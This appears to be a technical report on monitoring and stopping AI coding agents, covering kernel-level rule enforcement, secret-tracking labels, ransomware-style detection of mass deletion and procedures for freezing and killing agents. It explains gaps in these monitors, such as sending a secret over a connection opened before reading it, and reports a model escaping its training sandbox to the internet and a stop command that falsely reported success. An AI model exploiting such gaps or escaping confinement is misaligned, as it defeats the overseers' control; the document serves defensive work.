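To find out which rules people want, Zheng and colleagues surveyed 64 popular GitHub projects that keep instructions for agents in files named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. The 84 files, collected in May 2026, contained 2,116 statements. Language models extracted and classified them, and people checked a sample of 100. Of the statements, 1,361 (64%) told the agent what to do or what not to do, and the rest described the project. The instructions divided as follows:

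- 17% concerned only reasoning or communication, such as explaining a change before making it.
- 38% depended on what a file contains, such as a preference for one Javascript keyword over another. A code checker handles these better than a kernel monitor.
- 29% concerned a single event, such as pushing to the main branch.
- 16% concerned an order of events or a flow of data. At least one of these appeared in 81% of the projects.

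ActPlane targets the last two groups, 607 instructions in all. Only 26% of the instructions that a monitor could check, including those about file contents, spelled out the commands and paths it would need. For example, "Run the full test suite" becomes a rule only when someone finds out which command does that, and a ban on updating dependencies without approval depends on what the user has approved.

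A language model translated all 607 instructions into rules that compiled, at about three cents each. Two-thirds of the resulting clauses only send a notification, and network and cleanup operations each account for less than 1%. People seem to write these files to keep a workflow in order, so anyone building a tripwire will probably have to write the rules about deletion separately.

### How well the rules worked

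Zheng and colleagues then took 38 of the instructions and had a model write five short work sessions, or traces, for each. Two of the five comply with the instruction, though one of them looks like a violation. In the other three, the agent breaks the instruction directly through a tool call, through a script it wrote earlier, or through a file that appears harmless. A live agent then continued each trace for up to five more tool calls, and a language model judged the outcome. If a trace contained a violation, the monitor had to intervene and make the agent aware of it; otherwise, the monitor had to leave the trace alone.

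The evaluation compared ActPlane with three monitors that check tool calls: a language model that approves each call, pattern matching on commands, and FIDES, which tracks labels on the data that tools receive and return. It also tested ActPlane without its explanations.

| Monitor | Correct outcomes (of 190) | Violations resolved (of 114) | False positives (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
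| Pattern matching | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

Of the 190 traces, 76 comply, so a monitor that never intervened would score 40%. Scores of 45–49% are therefore poor. The three tool-level monitors did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but missed nearly all the hidden ones, where the tool call doesn't show the effect.

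ActPlane detected 77% of violations when it explained its refusals and 75% when it didn't. But the agent went on to comply after 98% of detections when it got the reason, compared with 31% when it got only a generic refusal. Most of the gap between 53.7% and 75.8% therefore reflects how the agent behaves after a refusal. For someone who mainly wants to prevent damage, the detection rate is more relevant, and ActPlane missed 23% of violations even with explanations.

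The 18 false positives are 24% of the compliant traces, which is too many for daily use. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of them to the translating model choosing patterns that also matched permitted actions. For example, a rule for "never modify upstream source code" would be too broad if it protected a whole folder that also holds the project's own patches. The version without explanations had only one false positive, probably because a mistaken `notify` has no effect if the agent never receives the message.

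Some rules were too narrow and missed violations. After the translating model was given evidence of the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to resolve, it revised its rules, and ActPlane then resolved 26 of the 28. The researchers reran only those 28 traces, so they didn't check whether the wider rules would block more legitimate work in other traces.

In a separate test of 361 workplace tasks, an agent without ActPlane behaved unsafely in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these using rules a model had written from the task description alone. The rules also fired on 16% of the tasks the agent had completed safely without them. Some of the failures, such as a change to a database, happened inside services, where ActPlane has no hooks.

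With 32 rules loaded and none firing, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's tool calls by 1.9% and a Linux kernel build by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%.

### Following a secret to the network

Another instruction in the survey forbids sending data from `.env` over the network. A `.env` file usually holds a project's passwords and access keys. A monitor that uses labels can refuse `connect` calls from any process that has read the file. But a process can connect first, then read the file and send its contents over the open connection. ActPlane misses this because it doesn't check individual sends.

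Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, close the gap by checking when a process creates a socket (its end of a connection), when it connects and each time it sends. Before a task starts, ContractWarden needs a contract that assigns one of three values to every file or folder on a list:

- `allow` adds no restriction.
- `deny` refuses attempts to open, create, truncate, delete or rename the item.
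- `no_egress` lets the agent use the item locally, but any process that reads it loses access to the network, as does any process that the data later reach along a path ContractWarden tracks.

A model can propose the values, but a person has to confirm each one. ContractWarden rejects a contract that omits an item or lists it twice. None of the three values gives an agent read-only access to a file, so to protect a photo archive from deletion, the user must hide it from the agent or add ordinary file permissions or a read-only mount.

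If a monitor loads its rules after the agent starts, the agent can briefly act without restrictions. ContractWarden's launcher therefore creates the agent's process but makes it wait before running the agent's program. The launcher sends the contract to a privileged service, with a handle that identifies the process. The service installs the rules, attaches the task's label to the process and reads it back to confirm it is there. The launcher lets the program run only after this check succeeds. If any step fails, the process stays blocked and the service undoes the installation.

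Cui and colleagues tested 19 properties 30 times each, and all 570 runs gave the expected result. The cases included sending over a connection that was already open, passing data through another process and failing to install a contract. Repeating the same 19 cases gives good evidence that the mechanism is consistent, but not that it would resist 570 different attacks. One case confirms a known gap, which is that a folder's rule covers a file 31 levels down but not one 32 levels down. The tests also used ready-made contracts, so they don't measure how well people choose the values in them.

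On three benchmarks that read files, ContractWarden added 12–13% to the running time in a virtual machine and 36–62% on physical hardware. Its checks do roughly the same work for each file operation, so they take up a larger share of the total time when the operation is fast. Without a monitor, one benchmark took 14.9 seconds in the virtual machine and 0.81 seconds on the physical machine. ContractWarden added 1.8 seconds to the first time and 0.47 seconds to the second, which is a shorter delay but a larger percentage.

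These benchmarks do little except open and read files, so a real agent would probably lose much less time. ActPlane's overhead in the same tests was 33–61% in the virtual machine and 137–179% on physical hardware, far more than in the replay and the kernel build.

### When labels never clear

In ContractWarden, a process that has acquired the `no_egress` label keeps it until it exits, even if someone removes the rule. This prevents an agent from sending a secret by first dropping the label it got from reading it. But a process also gets the label when it reads a secret it has no use for. For example, if an agent searches its project with `grep -r TODO .`, `grep` opens `.env` along with every other file and gets the label, and so does the harness when it reads the output. If the harness runs inside the controlled task and the model runs in the cloud, the harness can no longer reach the model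 and the session ends. ContractWarden has no list of permitted destinations that could make an exception for the model.

Searches like this cause false alarms in practice. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) traced 17 of its monitor's 74 false positives to broad reads that touched secret files. The risk grows with session length. If each action has a 1% chance of touching a labelled file, the chance that an agent is still unlabelled after *n* actions is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 100 actions and 13% after 200.

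*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this "label creep" in groups of agents that share a task. It measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. The share was lower when agents communicated directly rather than through a coordinator, which picks up every label it relays. It was also lower when one agent held all the sensitive tools. Adding agents reduced it too, but in densely connected groups the number of connections to monitor grew quadratically. Labels still spread in the best arrangement. The simulation used no language models, and a real policy might allow many of the labelled calls, so the results don't show how much work would fail.

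*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) measured completed work directly. When its system refuses a call, it offers the agent ways to continue, such as asking an authorised person to approve that one call. It can also start a disposable branch of the agent to read an untrusted web page. The branch returns only a value in a fixed format, such as a ticket number, and the main agent stays unlabelled. With one of the models tested, the full system completed 88% of simulated office tasks. It completed 56.5% without the branches and 35% without the suggested ways to continue. No attack succeeded in any of these versions, so the extra completed work didn't come from weaker protection. However, a branch that an attacker has taken over can still return a false ticket number.

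Labels can also expire. The documentation page *variables and actions* for Datadog, a commercial monitoring product, includes a rule that flags a suspicious program for five minutes. That is reasonable for an alarm, but an agent that has read a password could still send it after the label expires. Controlled exceptions are safer than expiry. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes declassification, which permits a specified release of sensitive information, and endorsement, which lets an agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. Both decisions must be made outside the agent, because labels don't restrict an agent that can remove them.

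### Who should write the rules

ActPlane lets agents write rules because an agent working on a project can easily find out which command runs the tests. But agents may write the rules badly. *CapLite* (2026) tested 15 small language models that wrote and updated their own access policies. The policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), models left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that needed it. This kind of mistake can make a rule for "the assigned nurse" give access to every nurse.

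An attacker who controls the agent can also make it write useless rules. ActPlane limits the harm by letting an agent add restrictions on itself and its sub-agents but not weaken any rule loaded before the agent started.

ContractWarden lets the user decide which files to protect, since the user knows best which ones are precious. But a user can forget to list a file, leaving it unprotected, or confirm a bad contract without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and they may approve contracts out of the same habit. One contract per task might get more attention than a long series of prompts, but Cui and colleagues haven't tested this with users.

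An operator, such as a company's security team, can write rules once, test them and keep them out of the agent's reach. The main drawback is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Sistla and colleagues needed 24 rules and several rounds of revision for one realistic policy. An operator's fixed rules also can't cover instructions that depend on the project or task, which made up about three-quarters of the checkable instructions in the ActPlane survey.

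It makes sense for the operator to write the rules against serious damage and for the user to list precious files. The agent can then add rules about workflow, where a mistake does less harm.

### Six rules for a coding agent

In this example, an agent works on a web shop in a folder called `shop`. The command `npm test` runs the tests, and `.env` holds the access keys. Before the agent starts, the operator loads the following rules, which apply to every process in the agent's cgroup.

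1. **Refuse writes, deletions and renames outside `shop`, a temporary folder and the package cache.** A rule like this would have saved everything in Matt Shumer's home directory except the project itself. It misses damage inside `shop` and changes that a background service makes for the agent.
2. **Refuse changes to `shop/.git` by any program except Git.** This protects the project's history from a faulty `make clean`. It misses Git's own destructive commands, such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted edits.
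3. **Refuse access to login keys, cloud credentials and Docker's socket.** This misses credentials in environment variables. It also misses keys that a helper program such as `ssh-agent` already holds in memory, because the agent can use those without opening a file.
4. **Refuse `git commit` unless `npm test` has succeeded since the last change to the source code.** This misses bugs that the tests don't cover, tests that the agent has altered so that they pass, and commits made with another Git client.
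5. **Refuse the database migration command unless the backup script has succeeded since the last migration.** This misses a backup that is empty or incomplete. It also misses programs that change the database by another route, such as the integration tests that wiped Bruno Lemos's live data.
6. **Once a process has read `.env`, refuse its network traffic except to the local machine and the model's provider, and pass the restriction on with the data.** This misses secrets that the agent sends to the provider as part of its prompt, and traffic that a local program forwards elsewhere. It will also block package downloads after a careless search, so the user needs a way to approve exceptions.

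All six rules would still let the agent delete every source file in `shop`, because a coding agent must be able to delete source files. To catch that, the tripwire has to check how many files the agent is deleting, how fast, and what it leaves in their place.

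## Recognising mass deletion and overwriting: methods from ransomware detection

Most methods for recognising destruction by its volume and pattern come from a decade of research on detecting ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Like an agent, ransomware reads, writes, renames and deletes files with the user's permissions, and each of those operations looks normal by itself.

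### The signals

To encrypt a file, ransomware reads it, writes an encrypted version and then overwrites or deletes the original. *CryptoLock (and Drop It)* (Scaife, Carter and colleagues, 2016) presented CryptoDrop, a Windows monitor that checks the user's documents for three effects of this process.

One sign of ransomware is a change in a file's type. Most formats have characteristic bytes at known positions, so a monitor can detect when a PDF's contents no longer match the format. Another sign is that the file no longer resembles its earlier version. CryptoDrop computes a similarity hash of the file before and after each change and compares the two, which gives a score from 0 (no more alike than random data) to 100. An encrypted file should score about 0 against its original.

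The third effect is a rise in randomness, which CryptoDrop measures as Shannon entropy:

H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of bytes with the value *i*, and the sum runs over all 256 possible values. A file that repeats a single byte has an entropy of 0, and encrypted data is close to the maximum of 8. Compressed formats such as `.docx` are already near 8, so encrypting them adds very little. CryptoDrop therefore uses a low threshold and reacts once the average entropy of what a process writes is 0.1 higher than that of what it reads.

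Each suspicious operation adds points to the process's score. CryptoDrop also gives points for deletions and for reading many types of file while writing only a few. At 200 points, it pauses the process's disk access and prompts the user to decide what to do. It acts sooner if all three effects have appeared.

Later systems also measured how many folders a process lists, what share of the machine's files it touches, and how much time passes between its writes to two different files. Some detectors also plant decoy files that no legitimate program should need.

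### CryptoDrop, ShieldFS and Redemption

Scaife and colleagues ran 492 working ransomware samples from 14 families against a folder of 5,099 documents. CryptoDrop stopped all of them, with a median loss of 10 files and a maximum of 33. One family, CTB-Locker, destroyed a median of 29 files because it starts with the smallest files, and the similarity hash doesn't work on files below 512 bytes. When the researchers removed those small files and reran one sample, the sample destroyed only 7 files.

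CryptoDrop flagged one of 30 ordinary Windows programs, the archiver 7-Zip, as it compressed the documents folder. Other programs sometimes came close to being flagged. Excel reached 150 points after someone filled in a few columns, drew two charts and saved the file.

For *ShieldFS*, Continella, Guagnelli and colleagues (2016) logged 1.7 billion file requests from 2,245 programs during about a month of normal use on 11 people's computers. They trained classifiers on these logs and on 383 ransomware samples. ShieldFS measures most activity as a share of the files on the machine, so it can adapt to computers with different numbers of files. It also uses copy-on-write to keep copies of files that a process is about to change.

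ShieldFS detected 298 of 305 new samples, and the other seven had encrypted fewer than 30 files each. Continella and colleagues don't give a median loss before detection, but ShieldFS restored 97,256 files in this test, or about 320 per sample, so it probably reacted much later than CryptoDrop and relied on its copies to make up for that. In cross-validation on the logs from normal use, the false positives came from Windows Explorer accessing a very large number of files and from one session of Visual Studio, a programming environment, that wrote 175 high-entropy files. The other 31 Visual Studio sessions caused no alarm.

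Kharraz and Kirda (2017), in *Redemption*, combined six signals in a weighted average:

score = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Each signal rᵢ is meant to lie between 0 and 1. The weights are 0.9 for a rise in entropy, 1.0 for the share of a file overwritten, 0.6 for a deletion, 1.0 for writing to many files in a folder, 0.7 for writing to unrelated types of document, and 1.0 for speed. Redemption suspends a process that scores above 0.12.

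In a test of 677 samples from 29 families, Redemption detected every family after a median of five files and recovered those files. The false-positive rate was 0.8%. Encryption and secure-deletion tools such as AxCrypt and SDelete scored well above the threshold. Kharraz and Kirda consider this unavoidable because these tools do the same things to files as ransomware.

They also tested the warnings on 28 people. All 28 noticed the alert about real ransomware and none let it continue, while 26 approved an encryption that they had started themselves. The participants showed much better judgement than the near-automatic approval of agents' permission prompts would suggest, possibly because the alerts in this study were rare enough that people read them.

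### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors catch nearly all the ransomware that researchers test them on. *ranDecepter* (2025) reports a test with 1,134 samples from 30 families, in which 895 samples caused no file loss. When entropy was the only sign that revealed a sample, the average loss was seven files.

*DEFEAT* (Ahmed, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 67 ransomware families and found that about 44% spread the encryption of one document over several files. For example, the ransomware may write the encrypted contents to a new file and then delete the original. A monitor that follows each file separately records a creation and a deletion that each look harmless. DEFEAT groups the events by shared kernel identifiers, similar names and location, then classifies each group as a whole. It reached 99.2% accuracy, compared with about 92% for three older detectors. It analyses stored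 logs, so in its present form it can't stop an attack in progress.

DEFEAT's false positives matter more for agents. It sorted the activity of benign programs into 51,048 groups, of which 956 looked enough like encryption to pass a first filter. It wrongly classified 272 of those as ransomware, which is 0.53% of all the groups but 28.4% of those that passed the filter. To pass, a group needs a write plus a read, a rename or a deletion. Coding agents routinely do this, so the higher rate is probably the better guide to how often such a detector would wrongly flag them.

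*Building a Robust Risk-Based Access Control System to Combat Ransomware's Capability* (Begovic, Al-Ali and Malluhi, 2026) tested a Linux detector on developers' tools. The detector blocked three ransomware families within 11 to 28 milliseconds. Its false-positive rate was 0.5–1% with rules and 1–2% with a learned model. The false positives came mainly from archiving with `tar`, copying with `rsync`, compiling with `gcc` and creating Python environments, all of which are routine work for a coding agent.

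Many evaluations leave out such work. The ten benign programs in *SHIELD* (2025) are video, image, search, download, archiving, wiping and encryption tools. They include no compiler or version control tool. *A Hybrid Framework For Crypto-Ransomware Detection In Enterprise Shared Storage* (2026) used 15 benign applications to mimic a person's activity. Low false-positive rates on these programs are weak evidence that a detector would raise few false alarms for an agent that runs a build every few minutes.

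NetApp, which makes storage systems, says its ransomware detector is unsuitable for test and development work that creates or deletes hundreds of thousands of files in a few seconds. The detector looks for surges and can't distinguish an application's own surge from an attack. Broadcom's *Troubleshooting NetApp Ransomware Alerts on VMware NFS Datastores* adds that the storage system can't observe the processes inside a virtual machine, so it may flag normal administration as an attack. A tripwire on the agent's own machine has an advantage because it can identify which process deleted a file and who created that file.

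### Which signals work for agents

The randomness, or entropy, of written data is nearly useless for detecting an agent's destructive actions. An agent that deletes a file writes no data to measure, and one that replaces a source file with a stub usually lowers the file's entropy. CryptoDrop counts only increases in entropy, and Redemption scores a decrease as 0.

Whether Redemption would stop a mass deletion depends on which of its signals count deletions as well as writes. Suppose `rm -rf` deletes a folder of mixed documents. The entropy and overwriting signals stay at 0. If the signals for breadth, document types and speed count only writes, only the deletion signal contributes, and the score is 0.6/5.2, or 0.115. The threshold is 0.12, so Redemption would allow the deletion. If those three signals also count deletions, and all reach 1, the score rises to 3.3/5.2, or 0.63, and Redemption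 would stop the command. But clearing out a project's downloaded packages could score about the same.

Scores also have to cover the whole session. CryptoDrop and Redemption score each process separately, which suits ransomware that does most of its work in one program. An agent starts a new process for nearly every command, and some commands start thousands more. `find` with `-exec rm {} \;` runs a separate `rm` for each file, so no single process deletes more than one. A tripwire can avoid missing such deletions by adding up the events from every process in the agent's cgroup.

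Loss of similarity is more useful, since it can reveal bad writes. CryptoDrop's hash is a poor choice for measuring it, because the hash needs at least 512 bytes and a stub may be shorter. For source code, a simpler measure is the share of old lines missing from the new version. If an agent replaces a 300-line file with a stub that keeps 6 of those lines, 98% of the file is gone. Moving a function to another file also produces a high figure, so one such change isn't enough for an alarm. The monitor must save a copy of the old text for the comparison before a program opens the file for writing, because programs often empty a file as they open it.

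Rate and breadth apply to agents unchanged, but they can't distinguish a destructive wipe from a legitimate cleanup. Some consumer software uses a simple count, such as Microsoft's file-synchronisation service OneDrive, which asks for confirmation before a large deletion. In the forum thread *OneDrive asks to "Delete these 13888 items?"* (glnzglnz, 2026), a Microsoft moderator gives the default threshold as 200 items. That threshold works for people, who seldom delete 200 documents at once, but an agent could exceed it with every software build.

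### Decoy files

*Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025) describes decoys as objects that nothing should alter during normal operation. A tripwire for agents should likewise react only when something writes to, renames or deletes the decoy. An alarm on reads would also go off at every broad `grep` search and whenever an agent opened a decoy just to see what the project contains.

The earlier a deletion reaches a decoy, the more files the decoy can save. If a command deletes *N* real files and *k* decoys in random order, it destroys N/(k+1) real files on average before it reaches the first decoy. With 5,000 files and 49 decoys, that is 100 files. Real commands usually go folder by folder, so putting a decoy in every important folder is better than putting many in one place.

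Ahmed and colleagues point out that sophisticated ransomware can recognise decoys and skip them. A careless agent has no reason to skip them, but it may delete one on purpose when a user asks for a tidy project, because a strange document called `do-not-touch.docx` looks like clutter. Git's `clean` command can also remove a decoy that isn't under version control. Decoys therefore make more sense in folders of photos or personal documents, where the agent has less reason to tidy up. They can also catch deletions by a background service such as Docker, which runs outside the agent's cgroup, provided the tripwire watches the decoy itself, not just the agent's processes.

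### A score for files that nobody can get back

Ransomware detectors try to work out whether a program is malicious. For an agent it is more useful to ask whether anyone will miss the files. A deletion does little harm if the agent created the file a minute ago, or if Git can restore it exactly. A tripwire can leave such files out and count the rest over a sliding window, which here covers the last ten seconds:

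S = Σ u(f) · g(f) · d(f)

The sum runs over every file *f* that the agent's processes deleted or overwrote during the window. The three factors are:

- **u(f)** is 0 if the agent created the file in this session and 1 otherwise.
- **g(f)** is 0 if a Git commit contains exactly this version of the file and 1 otherwise.
- **d(f)** is 1 for a deletion. For an overwrite, it is the share of the old lines that are missing from the new version.

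When the session starts, the monitor can list the files that match the last commit, then cross a file off when any program writes to it. At each deletion, the hook then needs only a quick check of this list instead of a slow lookup in Git. In the examples below, the tripwire fires at a score of 200, a threshold borrowed from OneDrive, and `rm` deletes 5,000 files a second.

When an agent switches to another branch, Git might replace or remove 400 files. The old versions are all in a commit, so g(f) is 0 for each file and the total score is 0. By default, Git refuses to switch if that would destroy uncommitted edits. If the agent forces the switch and loses edits in 12 files, the score is at most 12, which is too low to trigger the tripwire. That loss needs a separate rule against Git commands that discard edits.

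Suppose the agent cleans up dependencies by deleting `node_modules`, a folder of 30,000 files that holds a JavaScript project's downloaded packages. If the agent installed the packages earlier in the session, u(f) is 0 for every file, so the score is also 0. But if the user installed them last week, every file counts, because projects normally keep this folder out of Git. The score passes 200 almost at once, and the tripwire stops a harmless command.

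The remedy is to treat the package manager as another way to recover files. If Git has a committed lock file, which records the exact version of each package, g(f) can be 0 for the whole folder. This exception would miss any changes the user made to the packages by hand.

**The home-directory wipe.** An agent that sorts personal files needs write access to the home directory, so it can't be confined to one project. It runs `rm -rf` on the whole directory by mistake, starting with the user's documents. The agent didn't create any of these files and none are in Git, so the score reaches 200 after 0.04 seconds. If the kernel hook both counts and blocks deletions, it blocks the 200th, and 199 files are lost.

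| Event | Files affected | Score | Does the tripwire fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch switch without uncommitted edits | 400 | 0 | No |
| Cleanup of packages the agent installed | 30,000 | 0 | No |
| Cleanup of packages the user installed | 30,000 | 0 with the lock-file exception | No, but wrongly without the exception |
| Home-directory wipe | 199 before the first refusal | 200 | Yes |

A simple limit on the number of deletions and overwrites would have stopped all four. These results follow from the definitions and the assumed speeds, and a trial on real sessions would surely reveal more exceptions like the lock file.

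`rm -rf` carries on after an error and tries the next file. If refused deletions don't count towards the score, it falls back to 0 once the window has moved on, and the agent can delete another 199 files. The tripwire should therefore keep refusing deletions until someone resets it.

The Git factor is safe only while the repository exists. If the wipe starts with a fully committed project, the source files score 0, and then `rm` deletes the `.git` folder that could have restored them. The tripwire therefore needs the earlier rule that lets only Git change that folder.

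Ownership is also easy to get wrong. Many editors, and the command `sed -i`, save changes by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one. At the kernel level, the agent created the resulting file, even if the user wrote nearly all of its text. The new file should inherit the status of the one it replaces, which requires grouping like DEFEAT's. The exemption for the agent's own files should also expire, because six hours of an agent's uncommitted work may matter a lot to the user.

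A score that covers only a short window misses slow losses. Scaife and colleagues let CryptoDrop's score build up from the start of each process because ransomware can slow down to stay under the threshold in any window. ShieldFS checks both recent and long-term activity. An agent may also delete files slowly, without trying to hide, because it can wait half a minute for the model between commands. If each command deletes 50 photos, the ten-second score never goes above 50. A second total for the whole session, with a higher threshold, would catch this.

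No threshold on volume will protect a single valuable file. Deleting or overwriting a thesis adds 1 to the score, the same as for an unwanted screenshot, so the user has to protect the thesis by name or keep a copy.

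## Stopping the agent before the damage spreads

When a tripwire detects a wipe, it can block the next operation, freeze the agent's processes, kill them, cut their network access or stop the model from producing more output. These responses differ mainly in how much damage the agent does before they take effect.

### Refusing, freezing and killing

When the check refuses a deletion, no data is lost, even if the check is slow, because `rm` has to wait for the answer before the kernel changes anything on the disk.

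A kill triggered by a report of a deletion comes after at least one deletion has succeeded, and a fast program will have completed many more by then. A kill can still prevent the damage if its trip condition matches an earlier step. For example, ActPlane's rule against untested commits matches the start of `git`, which normally needs a few milliseconds to record a commit, so a quick kill should arrive first. ActPlane can also block an action. Zheng and colleagues suggest `block` for an agent that is writing to the wrong folder, because it can then try something else, and `kill` for a compromised agent, because it might look for a way around a block.

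Refusing an action partway through a sequence can cause problems. Some programs save a document by deleting the old version and then renaming the new one to replace it. If the tripwire allows the deletion but refuses the rename, the document seems to have vanished, although the new version still exists under a temporary name.

Freezing suspends processes without ending them. On Linux, the monitor writes `1` to `cgroup.freeze`, and the kernel suspends every process in the agent's cgroup, including any that start in the meantime. A process in the middle of a deletion will usually finish it first. Frozen processes keep their memory, their open files and their place in the program, so the monitor can let them continue after a false alarm. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five agent systems with conventional operating systems and found that none of the five documented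 a way to suspend a live run.

Cutting the network prevents further uploads and commands to remote machines. It doesn't stop local deletions, and it can't recall a request that has already left. It is useful even when the process is frozen, because the kernel continues to send data that the process handed over before the freeze.

### What each delay costs

The time a monitor spends deciding adds to the loss just as detection and the halt do, so the number of files lost is roughly

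L = r × (t_detect + t_decide + t_stop)

Here r is the number of files deleted per second, and L can't exceed the number of files the command can reach.

Suppose a command deletes 10,000 files a second, twice the speed assumed so far. The table shows how many files it deletes during each delay if the other two are negligible.

| Response | Delay | Files lost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal before the operation | Any | 0 |
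| Match in the kernel, then a kill | 176 microseconds | About 2 |
| Monitor in an ordinary program, then a kill | 50 milliseconds | 500 |
| Judgement by a language model, then a kill | 3.2 seconds | 32,000 |

The 176 microseconds is ActPlane's median time to observe a violation. Zheng and colleagues measured it for the start of a forbidden program, and it includes the time taken to launch the program, so it is only a rough guide to deletions. The 50 milliseconds is an assumption for a monitor that reads kernel events in batches. The 3.2 seconds is also an assumption, close to the average judgement time that Joos and Pradel measured for AgentBouncer.

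When a tripwire counts deletions, the files deleted before it reaches its threshold are lost too. If it fires at 200 deletions and the command deletes another 500 files in the 50 milliseconds before the kill arrives, 700 files are lost. Lowering the threshold to 100 would save 100 files but cause more false alarms. Having the kernel refuse further deletions as soon as the tripwire fires would save 500 files with the threshold still at 200.

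The decision time adds to the damage only if the command keeps running while the monitor decides. A tripwire can avoid this by freezing the group first and having the model judge the command afterwards. If detection takes 50 milliseconds and the freeze takes 5, the command deletes 550 files before it stops. If it also runs during the 3.2-second judgement, it deletes 32,550. When the freeze comes first, a slow judgement makes the user wait longer but doesn't cause the loss of more files.

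This matters even more when the model that decides whether to allow an action is unavailable. Li and colleagues sent five kinds of failed reply, such as an empty answer or a dropped connection, to the permission monitors of Claude Code and Codex. Both monitors blocked the action every time, but only after one to three minutes of retries. They check an action before it runs, so the wait does no damage. If a monitor let the command run during those retries, a command deleting 10,000 files a second could remove between 600,000 and 1.8 million files, more than most home directories contain.

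A tripwire can also reduce r. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends graduated responses, from throttling and pausing through isolation to termination. A filesystem layer or seccomp supervisor can throttle deletions by delaying its replies. At a limit of 100 deletions a second, an agent could delete 320 files during a 3.2-second judgement, instead of 32,000. But deleting 30,000 downloaded packages would then take five minutes, so the throttle should apply only to files that the user can't easily get back.

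### When one call deletes everything

The formula assumes that files disappear one at a time. But a single request to a cloud provider can delete a storage volume that holds a million files, and one `DROP DATABASE` statement can remove years of records. Once such a request has gone through, a monitor that responds after 176 microseconds saves no more data than one that responds after an hour.

The tripwire therefore has to check these operations before they leave the machine, for instance in the proxy that reads the agent's web requests. The check can be slow because agents make few such calls. A three-second wait before a database deletion is acceptable, but the same wait before every file deletion would make an ordinary build impractically slow.

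### Halting the model

The company that runs the model can also stop it from producing output. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system covers every research workload that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing.

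*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how the halt works. A monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the servers check its permission and refuse the request. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because earlier permissions are cached, and OpenAI is working to make it immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests that depend on it.

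At 10,000 deletions a second, a command can delete 350,000 files in 35 seconds. Even halting the model immediately wouldn't stop a deletion in progress, because `rm -rf` keeps running without the model. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt agents, points out that if a provider stops new output, the agent's software may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. It adds that stopping an agent effectively may require action in several places, each controlled by a different company. The model provider can withhold the next instruction, but killing the process that is deleting files requires control of the user's machine.

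A central halt is more useful against an agent that has disabled or evaded the monitor on its own machine, because the agent can't choose its next action without the model. It makes sense as a backup for a local tripwire, or when a company has to stop thousands of jobs at once.

The 35 seconds also start only when a person or monitor decides to intervene. On 20 September 2026, a model in an OpenAI training run reached the internet through a gap in its sandbox. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. Detection was slow compared with a file tripwire, but the failed shutdown caused ten times as much delay. Builders should therefore test the shutdown as thoroughly as the detector.

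### The stopping procedure

A tripwire on Linux can stop an agent in five steps:

1. **Freeze the whole group.** The monitor writes to `cgroup.freeze` and waits until the kernel confirms that every process has stopped. The monitor must run outside the group, or it will freeze itself. It then records the process tree, the command lines and the open files, because this information disappears when the processes die. If a frozen process still has a deleted file open, the monitor can copy the contents out through `/proc`, the kernel's directory of running processes.
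2. **Kill every descendant.** Since Linux 5.14, writing `1` to `cgroup.kill` ends every process in the group and its subgroups, including any that start during the kill. The monitor also has to stop containers and scheduled jobs that the agent started outside the group.
3. **Check that none survives.** The kernel's `cgroup.events` file contains the line `populated 0` when no live process remains. A process that is waiting for a disk or network drive may not die until that wait ends. The monitor should keep checking until then and not report success early.
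4. **Preserve the evidence.** The monitor copies the event log and the agent's transcript to a place the agent can't write to. It should also prevent automatic cleanup jobs from running, and nobody should save new files to the affected disk, because they may overwrite deleted data that a recovery tool could still find.
5. **Inspect half-written files.** The files most at risk are those that a process had open for writing when it died. The record from the first step identifies them. Databases and Git repositories have their own consistency checks, such as `git fsck`.

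Killing processes by name is risky. In two trials described in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), Claude Code tried to kill a script by searching for its name in the command lines of running processes. The test setup had passed the task prompt to Claude Code as a command-line argument, and the prompt mentioned the script, so the search also matched Claude Code's process and the agent ended its own session.

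Signaling a Unix process group, which reaches several related processes at once, is safer than searching for processes by name. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends killing the whole group when a user presses stop. But a program can leave its process group by starting a new session, as background services routinely do. It can't leave its cgroup without permission to move processes between cgroups, so the cgroup is the better choice where available.

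### When a stop command reports success too early

Li and colleagues tested how well three harnesses stop a background task. They ran each harness five times in a container and checked what was still running instead of relying on the harness's message. Claude Code's `TaskStop` command reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Its parent process was gone, so `init`, the system's first process, had become its parent. Codex stopped the right task by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool to stop them, and its list showed the process ID of a wrapper shell instead of the command's own ID.

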